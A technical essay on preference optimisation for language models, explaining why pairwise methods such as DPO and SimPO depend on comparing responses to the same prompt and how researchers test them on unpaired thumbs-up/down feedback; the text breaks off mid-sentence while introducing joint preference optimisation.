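# Preference Optimisation on Unpaired Feedback: Whether Pairwise Methods Transfer and How to Test Them Fairly

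## Kinds of feedback and the objective behind preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of its responses. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. Developers usually address this in two stages. They first train the model to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then they collect judgements of its responses, from people or from another model, and adjust it to increase the probability of the kinds of responses the judges liked.

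Most methods for the second stage assume that a judge saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). But chatbot users mostly see one response, and if they react at all, they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) that such feedback is far more plentiful and cheaper than comparisons, which generally come from paid raters. So it would be very convenient if pairwise methods also worked on single ratings. Whether they do depends on what information a comparison contains that a single rating lacks.

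### One log in four formats

In a small invented log, one user asked how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and a judge scored three responses from 0 to 4. Response A (freeze the wax, scrape it, iron the rest through paper) scored 4, B (scrape it and wash hot) scored 3, and C (use bleach) scored 0. Another user asked when high tide was and got a single response, D, a confident guess that scored 1.

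| Format | Wax question | Tide question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | A over B; A over C; B over C | no record |
| Binary labels (3 or more is good) | A good; B good; C bad | D bad |
| Ratings, one record per response | A 4; B 3; C 0 | D 1 |
| Rated list, one record per prompt | A 4, B 3, C 0 | D 1, a list of one |

The pairs keep only the order of the responses. "A over B" and "A over C" look the same in the data, even though B is also a good answer and C would ruin the tablecloth. D is lost because there is no other response to pair it with. Ties are lost too, and there can be many of them. To turn the rated responses in *HelpSteer2* into pairs for DPO, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) discarded every prompt whose two responses had equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,100 training prompts.

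Binary labels keep D, and they record whether a response is good, which a pair does not. But they lose the difference between A and B, and they depend on where the cutoff is set. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) converts the same set of 1-to-5 ratings in two ways. It counts a response as correct if it scores at least 4 for both helpfulness and instruction-following or, for a different use, only if it scores 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. In the wax log, moving the cutoff from 3 to 4 changes B's label from good to bad.

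Ratings preserve how far apart responses are in quality, provided that a 3 from one judge means about the same as a 3 from another. A rated list contains the same numbers as separate ratings but also groups the responses to each prompt, so anyone who has it can produce the other formats from it. Somebody must generate and judge several responses to every prompt, but rating them takes less work than comparing them all with each other. *HelpSteer* (2023), the forerunner of HelpSteer2, points out that the work of comparing grows with the square of the number of responses, while the work of rating grows in proportion to that number. Four responses need four ratings, or six comparisons if the judge compares every pair.

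Every row of the table except the first describes non-pairwise data. Unpaired feedback is a narrower category, a judgement on one response when no other response to the same prompt has been judged. D is the only example here. A, B and C look unpaired when each is on a separate line with its own thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the file also contains judgements on other responses to the same prompt.

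### What the standard datasets contain

Anthropic-HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, is the clearest example of pairwise data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two possible responses at its turn. They picked the more helpful and honest response or, when their job was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), each record consists of the conversation so far, a preferred response and a non-preferred one. It does not show how good either response was. The reported size of the dataset varies between papers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, whereas *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 118,263, so "trained on HH" does not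 specify which data an experiment used.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has the same format, but its pairs come from votes on Reddit comments. One comment counts as preferred to another if it has more votes and was not posted earlier.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes conversation trees built by over 13,500 volunteers, in which any message can have several alternative replies. Volunteers wrote nearly all of the messages, including the assistant's side (only 8,576 of the 161,443 are synthetic). Other volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message, and volunteers also scored single messages on five-point scales for things like quality and politeness. These scores are unpaired, but they come from contributors working through annotation tasks and mostly concern text that another person wrote.

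UltraFeedback (2023) consists of rated lists. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts, drew four models for each from a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 score the four responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for producing preference data, still takes its prompts for generating and judging responses from UltraFeedback.

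GPT-4 scored all four responses in one go, so it gave each UltraFeedback rating with the other three responses in view. Cui and colleagues did this to stop the standard drifting from one run to the next, and they have some evidence that it matters. They also had GPT-4 judge each response separately and give it one overall score, then trained reward models (separate models that predict how much a judge would like a response) with one set of scores or the other. On three collections of human comparisons, the two reward models did about equally well. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained with the overall scores picked the preferred response 62.0% of the time, against 65.2% for the other model. This is weak evidence about the effect of judging responses separately, because the overall scores also lumped the four aspects together, and Cui and colleagues offer both explanations.

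The same goes for HelpSteer2, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues chose this procedure because it gave better calibrated scores. An annotator who finds one response much better than the other can score them further apart.

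None of these datasets records thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses from the users who asked for them. Feedback from deployed systems does exist. For example, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) examines the feedback people gave the chatbot BlenderBot 3. But researchers don't usually use such feedback to compare training methods.

### The objective

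In the language of this field the model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Next to it sits the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Suppose that a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good each response is. The usual aim is then to find the policy that maximises

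$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

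This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} w(x,y').$$

The optimal policy is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

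Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to $Z = 2.79$ before rounding, so the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for drifting from the reference is weaker, and the best response gets probability 0.80. For a real model, the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text, which is why nobody computes it exactly.

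Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Replacing the optimal policy with the current one in the second term on the right gives the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, each of which is the true reward minus $\log Z = 1.03$. The differences between responses are therefore correct, but all the rewards for a prompt are shifted by the same amount, which varies from prompt to prompt.

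### From comparisons to the DPO loss

To learn from pairs one needs a link between rewards and choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which says that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is one point higher than another's wins about 73% of the time, whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore can't determine the level of the reward for a prompt, however many are collected. Wang and colleagues note that a response that a Bradley–Terry reward model scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one it scores 2 on another. This does no harm in pairwise training because adding any function of the prompt to the reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues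 show. A thumbs-up, however, does depend on the level, because the user judges whether a single response is good enough, with no second response to compare it with.

DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share a prompt. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other, and $\Delta_\theta$ for the lead of the first over the second in implicit reward. The loss is then an average over all the pairs in the dataset:

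$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. Each step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The push is strongest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The procedure needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training, which largely explains its popularity.

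The same idea extends to longer lists. Rafailov and colleagues note that the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings, leads to a similar loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes other losses, RRHF and PRO, that also work on a ranked set of responses. All of these need several responses to one prompt, as does SimPO, a 2024 method that drops the reference model but keeps the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response.

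KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) was designed by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) for binary labels, so it is not a pairwise method, although it is often listed with DPO and SimPO. Its loss takes one response at a time and compares that response's implicit reward with a reference point instead of with the reward of another response. Richemond and colleagues' own method, DRO, also takes single responses, each with a numerical reward.

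### Three ways to test without pairs

The familiar datasets consist of comparisons and rated lists, so testing KTO or similar methods requires creating or finding single-response data. Papers do this in different ways, and it's easy to read a result from one set-up as if it came from another.

**Broken-up pairs** are made by splitting each preference pair and labelling the preferred response good and the other bad, so $n$ pairs become $2n$ examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for most of their experiments, and they call the assumption behind it naive. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation, the standard input to TRL, its open-source library for this kind of training, is a prompt, a completion and a true-or-false label, but the library automatically splits any pairs a user supplies. A test on broken-up pairs shows whether a loss works without information about which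 two responses belong together. But both responses from each pair are still in the training data, and every prompt contributes exactly one good and one bad example, a balance that no real log would have. The labels can also misrepresent the judge's opinion. In the wax log, splitting the pair "A over B" would give B a thumbs-down, although the judge thought B was fine.

**Researchers can also sample one response per prompt from a paired dataset** and discard the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this too, which halved the data from UltraFeedback and cut OpenAssistant by 72%. They argue that the OpenAssistant version captures the setting of inherently unpaired data, because nobody wrote one reply in response to the alternatives. That is a fair point about the replies, but it doesn't apply to the labels, because the volunteers who ranked the replies could see the alternatives. For example,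 response B is labelled good if it is sampled from the pair "B over C" and bad if it is sampled from "A over B", so its label still depends on a response that has been removed from the dataset.

Richemond and colleagues' experiment fits neither description neatly. They turned UltraFeedback into records of a prompt, a response and a reward, but several records could share a prompt. To give KTO its binary labels, they labelled a response good if its reward exceeded the average of the current training batch, so a middling response could be good in one batch and bad in the next. Although the paper was motivated by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users, its data consisted of GPT-4's ratings of responses presented side by side.

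In **feedback collected unpaired**, a user sees one response and clicks, or doesn't. No second response existed, so there is nothing to discard, and the label is the user's verdict on that response by whatever standard they have. Some prompts are hard and attract mostly thumbs-down, others are easy, and good and bad labels aren't balanced within a prompt. A log of this kind consists almost entirely of records like D, the tide question with its one bad answer. A method can do well on broken-up pairs without having been applied to any such record.

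## Why DPO and SimPO need two responses to the same prompt

DPO can't use a record like D, the confident guess about high tide, because its loss requires a second response to the same prompt. We could drop the missing term from the loss or substitute a response to another prompt. Both are easy to code, but both bring back the partition function, which DPO avoids only by comparing responses to the same prompt.

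### How log Z(x) cancels

Write $\hat r^*(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of the optimal policy. For two responses to one prompt, the formula for the reward in terms of the policy gives

$$r(x,y_w) = \hat r^*(x,y_w) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad r(x,y_l) = \hat r^*(x,y_l) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same in both equations, because $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on which responses the judge saw. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes it:

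$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \hat r^*(x,y_w) - \hat r^*(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, so the DPO loss never has to compute $Z(x)$.

With a single response there is nothing to subtract, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ stays in the equation. With responses to two different prompts, part of it survives:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = \hat r^*(x_1,y_1) - \hat r^*(x_2,y_2) + \beta \log \frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}.$$

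The leftover term $\beta \log Z(x)$ always lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses to $x$ and the reward of the best possible response. It is close to the average when $\beta$ is large and close to the best when $\beta$ is small, so it measures how well the reference model can already do on that prompt. Richemond and colleagues treat it as the value of the prompt, $V(x)$. The optimal policy makes a response more likely than it was under the reference model if its reward is above $V(x)$, and less likely if its reward is below. Learning from one response therefore requires an estimate of $V(x)$, and that response alone is a very poor basis for one. The natural estimate is the response's own reward, which makes the implicit reward zero whatever the score was.

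### Two prompts with the same optimal policy

Let $\beta = 1$, and take two prompts, each with two possible responses that the reference model gives with equal probability. The rewards are 3 and 2 for the responses to prompt A, and 1 and 0 for those to prompt B. Then $Z$ is $0.5(e^3 + e^2) = 13.74$ for A and $0.5(e^1 + e^0) = 1.86$ for B, so $\log Z$ is 2.62 for A and 0.62 for B. Suppose users approve of any response with a reward above 1.5.

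| Response | Reward | User's label | Optimal implicit reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 3 | thumbs-up | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| A, worse | 2 | thumbs-up | −0.62 | 0.27 |
| B, better | 1 | thumbs-down | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| B, worse | 0 | thumbs-down | −0.62 | 0.27 |

The optimal policy treats the two prompts identically. Both responses to B are bad, but the policy must still answer B, so the best it can do is favour the less bad one.

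Suppose we pair A's worse response, which got a thumbs-up, with B's better response, which got a thumbs-down. The approved response has the higher reward, 2 against 1, but DPO compares only implicit rewards, and under the optimal policy the approved response's implicit reward is lower by 1. (Adding the missing difference in $\log Z$, which is 2, would give the correct lead of 1.) The optimal policy therefore has a loss of 1.31 on this pair, against 0.69 for the untrained model. Training on the pair moves the policy away from the optimum by making A's worse response more likely and B's better response less likely. The users' labels allow four such pairs across the two prompts. Under the optimal policy, the approved response has the higher implicit reward in only one of them, A's better response against B's worse one. Its implicit reward is lower in the pair described above and equal in the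 other two.

A loss that takes one response at a time and compares its implicit reward with a fixed threshold has the same problem. The two approved responses have optimal implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. The two disapproved ones have the same values, so no threshold can separate the approved responses from the disapproved ones. The users' bar of 1.5 corresponds to an implicit reward of −1.12 on prompt A and 0.88 on prompt B. Exact ratings wouldn't fix this, because a response with a reward of 2 should become less likely on prompt A, while one with a reward of 1 should become more likely on prompt B.

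The example is deliberately extreme. If $V(x)$ were the same for every prompt, a constant threshold would absorb it and do no harm. According to Richemond and colleagues, KTO assumes that $Z$ is constant across the prompts in a batch, while their method learns a value for each prompt. The harm from using a constant depends on how much prompts differ in difficulty, and I expect them to differ a lot in a log of real requests.

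### IPO and ORPO

Many variants of DPO apply a different function to the same lead, $\Delta_\theta$. Richemond and colleagues write DPO, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and an older method, SLiC, as one loss that applies a function $f$ to this lead. For DPO, $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, and for IPO, $f(z) = (z-1)^2$. IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, and it pulls the lead towards a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps widening it. But IPO still needs two responses to the same prompt to compute the lead.

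ORPO has no reference model. Its loss adds ordinary SFT on the preferred response to a term that compares the log-odds of the two responses, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens (the words and word pieces that the model predicts). Without the rejected response, only the SFT term is left, and it cannot use a thumbs-down. The comparison is closely related to SimPO's, which uses the gap in average log-probability. *RainbowPO* (2024) proves that the gap in log-odds is at least as large as SimPO's gap when the preferred response has the higher $p$.

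### SimPO and the level of a prompt

SimPO came from a complaint about DPO's implicit reward. That reward depends on the reference model, which plays no part when the trained model writes its responses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that among the training pairs that DPO had learned to rank correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability almost half the time. They therefore made the average log-probability itself the reward:

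$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\rho_w - \rho_l - \gamma)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\beta}{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. Meng and colleagues got good results with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

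This loss contains no $Z(x)$, so it might seem that SimPO could do without pairs more easily than DPO. A single-response version is simple to write down. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a good response and $-1$ for a bad one, and let $t$ be a fixed threshold:

$$\ell(x,y,s) = -\log \sigma\left(s\left[\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - t\right]\right).$$

Average log-probability measures how predictable a text is, which depends heavily on the prompt. In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of France gives each of the words "The capital of France is" a probability of 0.9, then "Paris" 0.95 or "Lyon" 0.02. With each word as one token, the right answer averages −0.10, and the wrong one still averages −0.74 because five of its six words are nearly certain. When the same model is asked for a poem, it has thousands of reasonable ways to continue at every word, so the typical word has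 a probability of only 0.2 in a fine poem and 0.12 in a clumsy one. The table uses $\beta = 2$ and sets the threshold at −2.35, halfway between the rewards of the wrong answer and the fine poem. The last column gives the weight, from 0 to 1, that the loss puts on changing each response.

| Response | Label | Average log-probability | SimPO reward | Direction and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | good | −0.10 | −0.19 | up, 0.10 |
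| "Lyon" | bad | −0.74 | −1.48 | down, 0.70 |
| Fine poem | good | −1.61 | −3.22 | up, 0.70 |
| Clumsy poem | bad | −2.12 | −4.24 | down, 0.13 |

When the responses are compared in pairs, the good one scores higher by 1.29 on the first prompt and 1.02 on the second, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the losses are similar, at 0.38 and 0.47. But no single threshold can separate good responses from bad ones across both prompts, since it would have to be below −3.22 to pass the fine poem and above −1.48 to fail "Lyon". The labels still push every response in the right direction, but the loss barely affects the clumsy poem and keeps raising the fine one's probability until its typical word has a probability of about 0.31, which is an unsuitable target for poetry.

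Pairs also help with words that two responses share. Suppose the preferred answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the rejected one is "The capital of France is Lyon". The answers are equally long, so the pairwise loss's upward and downward pushes on the first five words cancel exactly, leaving only those on "Paris" and "Lyon". A thumbs-down on the Lyon answer alone would also make its harmless opening less likely.

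Long responses would also tend to clear a fixed threshold more easily, because dividing by the number of tokens doesn't make the reward independent of length. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues still found a rank correlation of 0.34 between average log-probability and length after SimPO training, compared with 0.82 without the division.

### Published single-response versions

No published version of SimPO seems to learn from both good and bad labels on single responses. The closest is SimNPO, which learns only from bad responses. It comes from research on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular texts, such as copyrighted or hazardous material.

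Its predecessor is NPO. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats every text to be forgotten as a rejected response and drops the preferred response from the DPO loss. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, then replaced DPO's implicit reward with SimPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

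This is the bad-label half of the single-response loss above, with $t = -\gamma$, apart from the constant in front. Fan and colleagues normally set $\gamma$ to 0, which puts the threshold at the highest possible log-probability. They also train on ordinary text that the model should retain. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, they used Llama-2-7B-chat and removed 5% of the data. SimNPO scored 0.99 for forgetting and NPO scored 0.79. A score of 1 means a statistical test can't distinguish the model from one that was not trained on that 5%. General usefulness was about the same for both (0.58 and 0.57, down from 0.62).

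We can learn little about thumbs-down feedback from these results. SimNPO gives the most weight to texts with a high average log-probability. This makes sense in unlearning, where a high value often means the model has memorised the text. With user feedback, it may only mean that the question has a predictable answer. Results are mixed even in unlearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often moves the model far from the original and makes it much less useful, even when training includes text to retain. Meng and colleagues themselves warned that SimPO could in principle degenerate without a penalty for drifting from the original model, although they saw no sign of this in well-tuned runs on pairs. SimNPO remains in use, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as working without paired preferences.

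*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2025) is an intermediate case. It defines its loss on pairs, as the geometric-mean token probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. Because each term depends on only one response, anyone could also compute the loss on single responses, with no threshold to choose. But each response is weighted by its geometric-mean probability, so more predictable responses still get more weight. In the invented example, the weight is 0.48 for "Lyon" and 0.12 for the clumsy poem. Pairs limit the harm from this weighting by guaranteeing that each prompt has one preferred and one rejected response, and Xiao and colleagues trained only on pairs.

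### What pairs leave undetermined

In the two-prompt example, the gap in reward is the same on both prompts, so comparisons can't reveal that A's responses are both good and B's both bad. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training recovers the probability of each preference if the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, and the closest approximation the model allows if it doesn't. But even a perfect fit doesn't determine how high the rewards are on each prompt, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model trained on comparisons "not an absolute measurement device".

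DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two implicit rewards but not on their absolute values, and this affects training too. If only two responses were possible, their probabilities would have to sum to one, so a difference of 1 would determine both rewards. A real model can shift probability to many other responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, point out that under DPO even the best response can become less likely throughout training, as long as its lead over the others keeps growing. They propose a loss that also determines the rewards' absolute values.

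Binary labels, by contrast, could show a developer that the model does worse on prompt B than on prompt A and needs better responses to B, but they don't rank the two responses to either prompt. A single thumbs-down may mean that the response is poor for its prompt, or that the model always handles that prompt poorly.

Datasets made by splitting pairs into single labelled responses hide this ambiguity. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winners and losers for each prompt are drawn independently, the Bradley–Terry score can be written as $\log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of winners and losers. If these pairs are split, an ideal classifier that predicts the label from the prompt and response recovers exactly this score, because every prompt has as many good labels as bad ones. In a real log, the classifier's score also includes the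 log-odds of approval for the prompt. This adds 2.2 where users approve of 90% of responses and subtracts 2.2 where they approve of 10%, so a mediocre answer to an easy question can outscore an excellent answer to a hard one.

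## Turning unpaired data into pairs

A developer with ratings or thumbs-up/down labels can use DPO or SimPO unchanged by converting the data so that every record has a preferred and a rejected response. When several rated responses share a prompt, the developer only needs a rule for pairing them. When a prompt has only one response, as the tide question does, the developer must add something the log doesn't contain: a response to another prompt, a new response from a model, or a guessed label.

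### Pairing rated responses to the same prompt

In the wax log, response A scored 4, B scored 3 and C scored 0. A developer could pair the best response with another chosen at random (A over B, or A over C), with the worst one (A over C) or with every other one (A over B and A over C). Using all possible pairs would add B over C. Under all of these rules, $Z(x)$ cancels and DPO does not use the size of the score gap.

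The rules differ mainly in how they treat B. Pairing only the best response with the worst leaves B out. Pairing A with each of the others makes the loss push B down as hard as C, although B is a good answer. With all the pairs, B is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so the two pushes cancel at the start of training. But a prompt with ten responses then produces 45 pairs, while a prompt with two produces only one, so a few prompts with many responses can dominate training unless the developer reduces their weight.

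Pairs are more likely to be labelled in the wrong order when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose two responses truly differ by one point, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The scores then come out in the wrong order 24% of the time, compared with 2% for a true difference of three points. Pairing the best response with the worst therefore gives the fewest reversed pairs, but the model learns nothing about finer differences. Requiring a minimum score gap has much the same effect. Tied responses have no order, and the simplest remedy is to drop them, as Wang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2. However, that also removes every prompt on which all the responses were equally bad, which may be where the model most needs to improve.

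Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, compared several pairing rules on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses per prompt. They started from Llama-3-8B after SFT. Their reward, $p$, is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and uses no reference model. They compared the best response with the other three in two ways, by summing three separate losses, $-\log\sigma(p_1-p_i)$, and by combining the differences in a single loss, $-\log\sigma(3p_1-p_2-p_3-p_4)$. They did the same with all six pairs. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on MT-Bench (80 tasks, scored out of 10) and Arena-Hard (500 technical prompts, win rate against an older GPT-4).

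| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.62 | 3.3 |
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best against the rest, separate losses | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| Best against the rest, merged loss | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| All six pairs, separate losses | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| All six pairs, merged loss | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| DPO | 5.93 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 5.97 | 23.4 |
| KTO | 5.87 | 12.8 |

I don't think the table supports Xie and colleagues' conclusion that a developer needs only one best response, set against all the others in a merged loss. The separate and merged losses for the best response should behave almost identically. If each lead is 0.1, the separate loss weights every pair by 0.48 and the merged loss by 0.43, and Xie and colleagues found similar training curves for the two. Yet the separate loss scores 5.1 on Arena-Hard and the merged loss 21.6, while with all six pairs the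 merged loss does worse. Much of the spread probably comes from individual training runs rather than the pairing rules. Xie and colleagues also didn't test pairing the best response with only the worst.

They also trained $p$ without pairs, towards each response's rating (rescaled to between 0.1 and 1). The two versions scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench (4.38 and 4.43) but above it on Arena-Hard (12.8 and 13.1). In the first version's training logs, the probabilities of all four responses rose together and the best response's lead shrank, which a pairwise loss would have penalised.

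### Contrasting responses to different prompts

Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) takes its rejected responses from other prompts as well. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, compare every preferred response in a training batch with every rejected one. With $M$ preferred and $N$ rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\omega_{ij}\big[\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_j,y_{l,j})\big]\Big), \qquad \omega_{ij}\propto e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}.$$

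Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two prompts after a small sentence-embedding model turns them into vectors, and $\tau$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The weights for each preferred response sum to one.

This loss omits the leftover difference in $\log Z(x)$. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar values of $Z(x)$ and that the weights suppress any remaining difference, though they list the assumption of a constant $Z(x)$ among the method's limitations. But similarity of topic is a poor guide to difficulty. "Prove that 17 is prime" and "Prove that 2^61 − 1 is prime" differ only in the number, but a model may prove the first easily and be unable to prove the second.

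The suppression is also fairly weak. In a batch of eight intact pairs, with $\tau = 0.5$ as in the paper and the other seven prompts all at a distance of 0.9, the rejected response to the same prompt gets 46% of the weight and the seven unrelated ones share the other 54%. At the start of training, the same-prompt contrast contributes about six times as much gradient as each unrelated one. But the weight is inside the sigmoid, so the gradient from a heavily weighted contrast shrinks faster as its lead grows. Once every lead has reached 3, the ratio is below three to one.

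In the experiments, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred responses from the Anthropic-HH test set. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| RPO, broken-up pairs | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| RPO, intact pairs | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 |

Training on intact pairs always works best. On broken-up pairs, RPO does worse than KTO on both Llama models but clearly better on Mistral. Its lead on Mistral is partly due to the choice of $\beta$. Yin and colleagues used 0.1 throughout, but KTO's win rate on Mistral rises to 65.2% with $\beta = 0.5$. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is around three percentage points. Yin and colleagues did not test SimPO.

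Weighting every contrast in the batch equally lowered Mistral to 68.4, below DPO, so indiscriminate pairing across prompts seems to hurt. Increasing the batch size from two pairs per GPU to eight raised the win rate from 71.5 to 78.5, probably because a small batch rarely contains two related prompts.

None of these runs used real unpaired feedback. Broken-up pairs are an easy case for RPO because each response was labelled by comparison with another response to the same prompt. In the earlier two-prompt example, the optimal policy is consistent with every cross-prompt contrast built from such labels, but with only one of the four built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. RPO could run on a log of these ratings without code changes, but we can't tell from its published results how well it would perform.

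### Asking judges to compare across prompts

Another option is to have people judge the cross-prompt comparison directly. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two prompts, each with one response, and asked which response answered its own prompt better, with "equal" allowed. No prompt needs a second response, so the tide answer could be paired with an answer to another question. The method does need new judgements, so existing thumbs ratings aren't enough.

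Bansal and colleagues collected about 50,000 comparisons from ChatGPT for $100, and another 2,000 from people. Some compared responses to the same prompt, and others compared responses to different prompts. The data were summaries of Reddit posts and the helpfulness dialogues from Anthropic-HH. People found comparing across prompts somewhat harder, and their agreement fell from 69% to 62% on the summaries and from 70.1% to 68.8% on the dialogues.

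Some comparisons paired a response that had beaten its rival on one prompt with a response that had lost on another. The earlier winner failed to win 48% of the time, losing 19% of comparisons and tying 28% (figures are rounded). Noisy judgements explain part of this, but it also fits with response quality varying a lot between prompts.

Their loss, joint preference optimisation (JPO), is the DPO loss with the probability of the prompt and response together in place of the probability of the response alone:

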